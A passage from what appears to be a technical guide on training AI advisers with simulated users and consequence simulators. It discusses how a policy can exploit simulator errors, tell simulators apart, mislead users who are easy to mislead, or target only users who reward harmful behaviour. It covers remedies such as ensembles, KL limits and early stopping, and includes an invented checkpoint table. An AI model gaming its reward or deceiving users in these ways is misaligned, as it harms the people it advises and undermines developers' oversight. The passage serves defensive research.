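A language model playing a user reacts much more predictably than people do, so training with it exposes a policy to only a narrow range of behaviour. Suh and colleagues compare this to training robots in simulation, where engineers vary friction and visual appearance so that the robot does not rely on one setting. The developer of a consequence simulator can vary the underlying models, the simulated users' personas and the randomness of their replies. *LOGIGEN*'s agent, for example, held up better with an unfamiliar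 simulated user after training with one whose replies varied more.

Training against several different simulators reduces the reward for exploiting an error that only some of them share. Suppose a developer has no records for option C and draws one of four outcome models at random for each rollout. If one model assumes that 70 percent of such televisions have 8K and the other three correctly assume 30 percent, recommending C earns 0.36 under the mistaken model and −0.36 under the others. The average is −0.18, so training discourages the recommendation. If three of the four models assume 70 percent, the average is +0.18 and training encourages it.

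Suh and colleagues tested several ways to make role-playing users more realistic, all with the same 14-billion-parameter model. The table shows how the trained assistants did on WildBench, which uses real conversations, and with a simulated user that none of them had trained with.

| Simulated user in training | Win rate over the original assistant on WildBench | Score with the held-out user, out of 100 |
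|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 61.1 |
| Role-playing | 55.4% | 73.0 |
| Role-playing after a real person's first message | 59.9% | 74.7 |
| Role-playing with random personas | 61.3% | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on people's messages | 68.4% | 82.8 |

Personas and real first messages both helped, but less than fine-tuning the simulated user on what people actually wrote. Using a larger model for the role-playing user with personas brought no significant gain. For the fine-tuned user, going from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate over the original assistant from 68.4 to 75.0 percent. A developer with a limited budget should therefore collect human conversations before paying for a larger simulator. The study's human participants did not try the assistants trained with personas or real first messages, so only automated tests support those remedies.

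Variety also protects less if the policy can tell which simulator it is dealing with. Williams and colleagues found that a policy could learn to behave harmfully only towards users who would reward it. Similarly, a policy might use one trick on a simulated user that writes formally and another on one that makes typos. To make this harder, the developer can draw the opening messages from a common pool and choose the simulator afterwards. In longer conversations, the simulator's later replies may still reveal which one it is.

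### Fit the simulated user to people

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* gives a mathematical reason to make the simulated user more accurate. Let δ_i be the average distance between the probabilities of the real and simulated users' replies at turn i, and let R_max be the largest possible reward per turn. Over H turns, numbered from 0, the policy's total simulated and real rewards differ by at most

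R_max Σ_i (H − i) δ_i

With seven turns, a distance of 0.05 at each turn and R_max = 1, the difference is at most 1.4. The bound grows with the square of the conversation's length because an early error affects every later turn. If the reward arrives only at the end, as in the paper's experiments, the same proof gives the smaller bound R_max Σ_i δ_i, which is 0.35 here. In both cases, δ_i is an average over the policy's own conversations with real people, so a value measured before training may not hold for the trained policy.

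The paper's method first fine-tunes a simulated user to imitate the user's side of recorded conversations, then freezes it and uses it to train the assistant. The simulated user is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the assistant is a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Conversations last up to seven rounds, and the assistant receives its reward only at the end. In the maths task, a language model checks the final answer. In the editing task, the reward is BLEU, which measures how closely the text matches a reference.

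| How the assistant was trained | Document editing (BLEU) | Maths tutoring (correct answers) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| On fixed conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| With an ordinary prompted user | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| With the fine-tuned user | 34.6 | 91.5% |

In editing, training with the ordinary simulated user made the assistant worse, while training with the fine-tuned one improved it slightly. In maths, the assistants trained with the two simulated users differed by 2.2 points, well within the variation between runs.

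These results are weaker evidence about human users than the paper suggests. According to its appendix, the much larger language model Qwen3-235B played the user in the fine-tuning conversations, which the paper describes as real human conversations. The same model also played the user and judged the answers in the tests, so the simulated user had learned to imitate the one the assistant would later meet. The editing result is good evidence that a mismatch between training and test users can do harm, but the experiment doesn't test whether this method makes a simulator more like a person. The policy also trained for only 10 steps on maths and 20 on editing, which gave it little time to find rare errors.

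*MIMESIS*, released in October 2026, starts from human conversations. Its developers trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to predict what users write next, then fine-tuned them on conversations in which people had explained why they sent each message and how they reacted to the replies. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to teach the models 13 behaviours found in real conversations, such as hiding the criteria for a good answer or gradually changing the requirements. The reward depended partly on whether the behaviour came at a natural moment and fitted the scenario.

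Purpose-built user simulators reproduced the difficulty of dealing with people better than general-purpose models did. An agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6 percent of customer-service tasks with real users, but 82.4 to 84.4 percent when leading commercial models played the user. With the purpose-built simulators, its success rate was within 10.3 points of its rate with real users.

The developers then froze the 9-billion-parameter *MIMESIS* and trained agents with it as the simulated user. They trained other agents in the same way with GPT-5.5 as the user, then tested both groups in eight environments with nine other simulated users. The agents trained with *MIMESIS* scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.54 compared with 26.10 for those trained with GPT-5.5. The difference ranged from 1.46 points with Claude Opus 5 as the user to 4.55 points with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

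The advantage therefore carried over to unfamiliar simulators, but no people tested the agents. *MIMESIS* may also have helped simply by being a more demanding user than GPT-5.5. Training another agent with an equally demanding but unrealistic user could separate the effects of realism and difficulty.

The average rose further, to 31.09, when a coaching model read the simulated user's private thoughts and wrote notes on how the agent could have done better. The notes affect the agent's training but are not part of its input when it replies. If an adviser were trained this way, the policy would have another way to learn from errors in the simulated user's thoughts, so a developer should add the notes only after checking those thoughts against what real people report.

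The preference study by Suh and colleagues is still the best evidence from people. A realistic simulated shopper also falls for the lies that work on real shoppers, so training with one is safe only if the reward depends on a correct outcome.

### Update the simulator as the policy changes

Both *MIMESIS* and the fine-tuned user in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* stayed frozen while the policy trained. Freezing a simulator keeps it from drifting with the policy, but also leaves every error in place for the policy to exploit. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator must remain realistic as the assistant changes, and suggest retraining it repeatedly.

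When training an adviser model, the developer could pause every few hundred steps, collect the latest policy's answers that the simulator rates highly, and find out what real people do after reading them. These people's choices become new training examples for the simulated user. If the developer also learns how those choices turned out, it can use the results to correct the outcome model. Sampling from the highest-scoring answers reduces the number that need checking. If the simulator overrates a fifth of them, a check of 20 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one overrated answer.

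The new examples must come from outside the simulation, because a simulator retrained on its own rollouts would relearn its existing errors, perhaps with more confidence. The most direct evidence for this remedy is still the study by Lin and colleagues, in which results from real experiments largely preserved the predictor's ranking.

Updating the simulator is slow when real outcomes take a long time to observe. A shop learns within days whether a customer returns a television, but a pension adviser might wait decades to learn how their advice turned out. Each update also changes the scale of the simulated reward, so the developer has to rescore earlier checkpoints before comparing them with new ones.

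Shorter simulations reduce exploitation between updates. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of a real conversation and simulating only a few turns. If the reward comes at the end and the simulator's error is the same at each turn, simulating two turns instead of seven reduces the bound on the simulator's total error by more than two thirds. But the policy gets less practice with the later effects of its advice.

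### Penalize answers on which simulators disagree

When no record exists, disagreement between simulators can warn that a prediction is unreliable. Suppose K outcome models give answer y the average simulated rewards S_1(y) to S_K(y). The developer can train on

R(y) = S̄(y) − λ D(y)

where S̄(y) is the mean of the K scores, D(y) is their standard deviation and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (It is separate from the weight on KL divergence, for which λ stood earlier.)

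The idea comes from offline model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record and cannot try anything in the real environment. To discourage the agent from exploiting errors in its model of that environment, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the predicted reward r̂ for taking action a in state s:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

In their experiments, each of several learned models estimates the uncertainty of its own prediction, and u is the largest of these estimates. They prove that if u is at least as large as the model's error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized simulated return never exceeds its real return. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) instead uses disagreement between models, ending the simulated episode with a large negative reward when their predictions differ by more than a threshold.

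For example, suppose four outcome models estimate the chance that option C has 8K at 90, 90, 70 and 30 percent, and the true figure is 30 percent. If 90 percent of shoppers follow a recommendation of C, the simulated rewards are 0.72, 0.72, 0.36 and −0.36, with a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.44. With λ = 1, the penalized reward for recommending C is −0.08, so training favours saying that no option has confirmed 8K, which earns 0. With λ = 0.5, recommending C earns 0.14, and training still favours it. To prevent this, λ has to exceed about 0.82.

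If all four models estimate 70 percent, each simulated reward is 0.36 and D is zero. The penalized reward is then 0.36 for any λ, although the true utility is −0.36. The guarantee doesn't apply because the penalty is zero while the error is 0.72. This failure is likely when the models were trained on similar text, especially when they are copies of one model with different random seeds. Training can make it more likely, because the penalty moves the policy away from claims on which the models' estimates differ and towards claims that all of them wrongly accept.

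Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that cautious scoring with several reward models always reduced overoptimization under PPO, and that adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance. But Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that some exploits survived because every reward model made similar mistakes. Groups of reward models generalized better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. A developer should therefore choose outcome models from different families, though this doesn't ensure that their errors differ.

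The penalty also needs many rollouts. If four models all estimate a 70 percent chance of 8K and each simulates one purchase, worth 1 or −1, the results have a standard deviation of about 0.92 even though the models agree exactly. Averaging 25 rollouts per model reduces this to about 0.18 but takes 100 rollouts per answer. Asking each model for a probability would take less compute.

Penalizing disagreement can also lower the reward for good advice. If the four models score a sound but unusual recommendation at 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, its mean is 0.5, but its penalized reward at λ = 1 is only 0.1. A bland answer that all four score at 0.2 would get a higher reward. If the policy starts giving vague answers or declining to recommend anything, λ may be too high.

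### Limit drift and stop early

All of these remedies leave some errors undiscovered. A limit on KL divergence restricts how far the policy can go in exploiting them, even if nobody knows what they are. If the starting model gives a certain kind of answer with probability p, a policy within K nats of it can give that kind of answer with probability at most q, where

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = K

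If 1 percent of the policy's answers use the exploit before training, limiting KL divergence from the starting policy to 0.1 nats allows that share to rise to at most 8 percent, and a limit of 1 nat allows 36 percent. With true utility between −1 and 1, each additional use lowers utility by at most 2, so at 0.1 nats the exploit can lower average utility by no more than about 0.14. The same limit restricts useful changes, including any needed to make the policy more honest.

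This calculation applies to one prompt, but developers usually measure the average divergence over all prompts. A policy could then use most of the allowed divergence on a few people. Suppose 2 percent of users are easy to mislead. If the policy learns to always give them an answer that initially had a probability of 1 percent, the divergence is 4.6 nats on each of their prompts, but this adds only 0.09 nats to the average. Developers should therefore also measure divergence separately for different groups of users.

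Adding a KL penalty to the reward does not by itself set a firm limit on how far the policy moves from its starting point, and Gao and colleagues found that it improved true reward no more than stopping training earlier did. Either way, the developer has to decide when to stop, and cannot tell this from simulated reward. The developer should therefore save checkpoints, measure real outcomes for several of them, and keep the one with the best results.

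Choosing the best checkpoint also favours lucky measurements. Suppose eight checkpoints are equally good, and the developer tests each on 250 people whose utilities have a standard deviation of 0.8. The highest of the eight averages will exceed the true value by about 0.07. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new participants gives an unbiased estimate.

### A worked choice for the shopping adviser

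For the adviser in the RLHS experiments, a table already determines the outcomes, so the developer should use it. The simulated shopper reads the adviser's answer and the prices, but not the table, and outputs only the letter of its chosen option. A program then looks up that option's features in the table and calculates the reward with the utility formula, which also accounts for the cheaper suitable option that partial hindsight left out. No language model needs to predict the outcome or rate the service. A small KL limit should preserve the starting model's polite style, and occasional human ratings can check whether it does.

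Only the shopper is still simulated. The developer could simulate shoppers with three models, one fine-tuned on real shopping conversations and two from different families, drawing their opening messages from the same pool and letting their replies vary. A disagreement penalty would add little because the outcomes are known. It would be more useful for questions whose answers aren't recorded, such as whether the shopper will still like the television next year.

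Even with correct outcomes, the policy can exploit errors in how simulated shoppers behave. It might learn to list all 24 features of the three televisions in abbreviations. A language model could read this answer easily and buy the right television, while people misread it and buy the wrong one. The invented results below illustrate this, with 250 real shoppers tested at each checkpoint.

| Training step | Simulated reward | Real utility | Simulated shoppers who bought an unsuitable option | Real shoppers who did |
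|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 15% | 17% |
| 200 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 5% | 7% |
| 400 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 2% | 9% |
| 600 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 1% | 19% |

The developer should set the stopping rule before training begins. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 0.07. A reasonable rule is to stop when real utility falls more than 0.14 (two standard errors) below the best earlier checkpoint.

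At step 400, the rule does not yet apply, but simulated reward has risen by 0.11 without any real improvement. Real shoppers are also buying unsuitable televisions more than four times as often as simulated ones. This is a reason to pause and read the conversations that led to those purchases. If training continues, real utility falls to 0.17 below its best value by step 600, and the developer should stop then.

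Two measurements take little enough compute to repeat at every checkpoint. The first is the reward with a held-out simulated shopper, which may reveal a problem before the next human test. The second is the share of answers that contradict the table on any of the eight features. The utility formula counts only the required feature and the price, so it would miss a false claim about HDR. Training should stop if the share of contradictions clearly rises, even if utility is still improving.

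In this example, the developer would return to step 200, because step 400 brought no detectable benefit and moved the policy further from its starting point. The developer can then use the choices real shoppers made at steps 400 and 600 to help retrain the simulated shopper before resuming training. If the developer wants to release the step-200 version of the adviser instead, they should first test it with 250 new shoppers.
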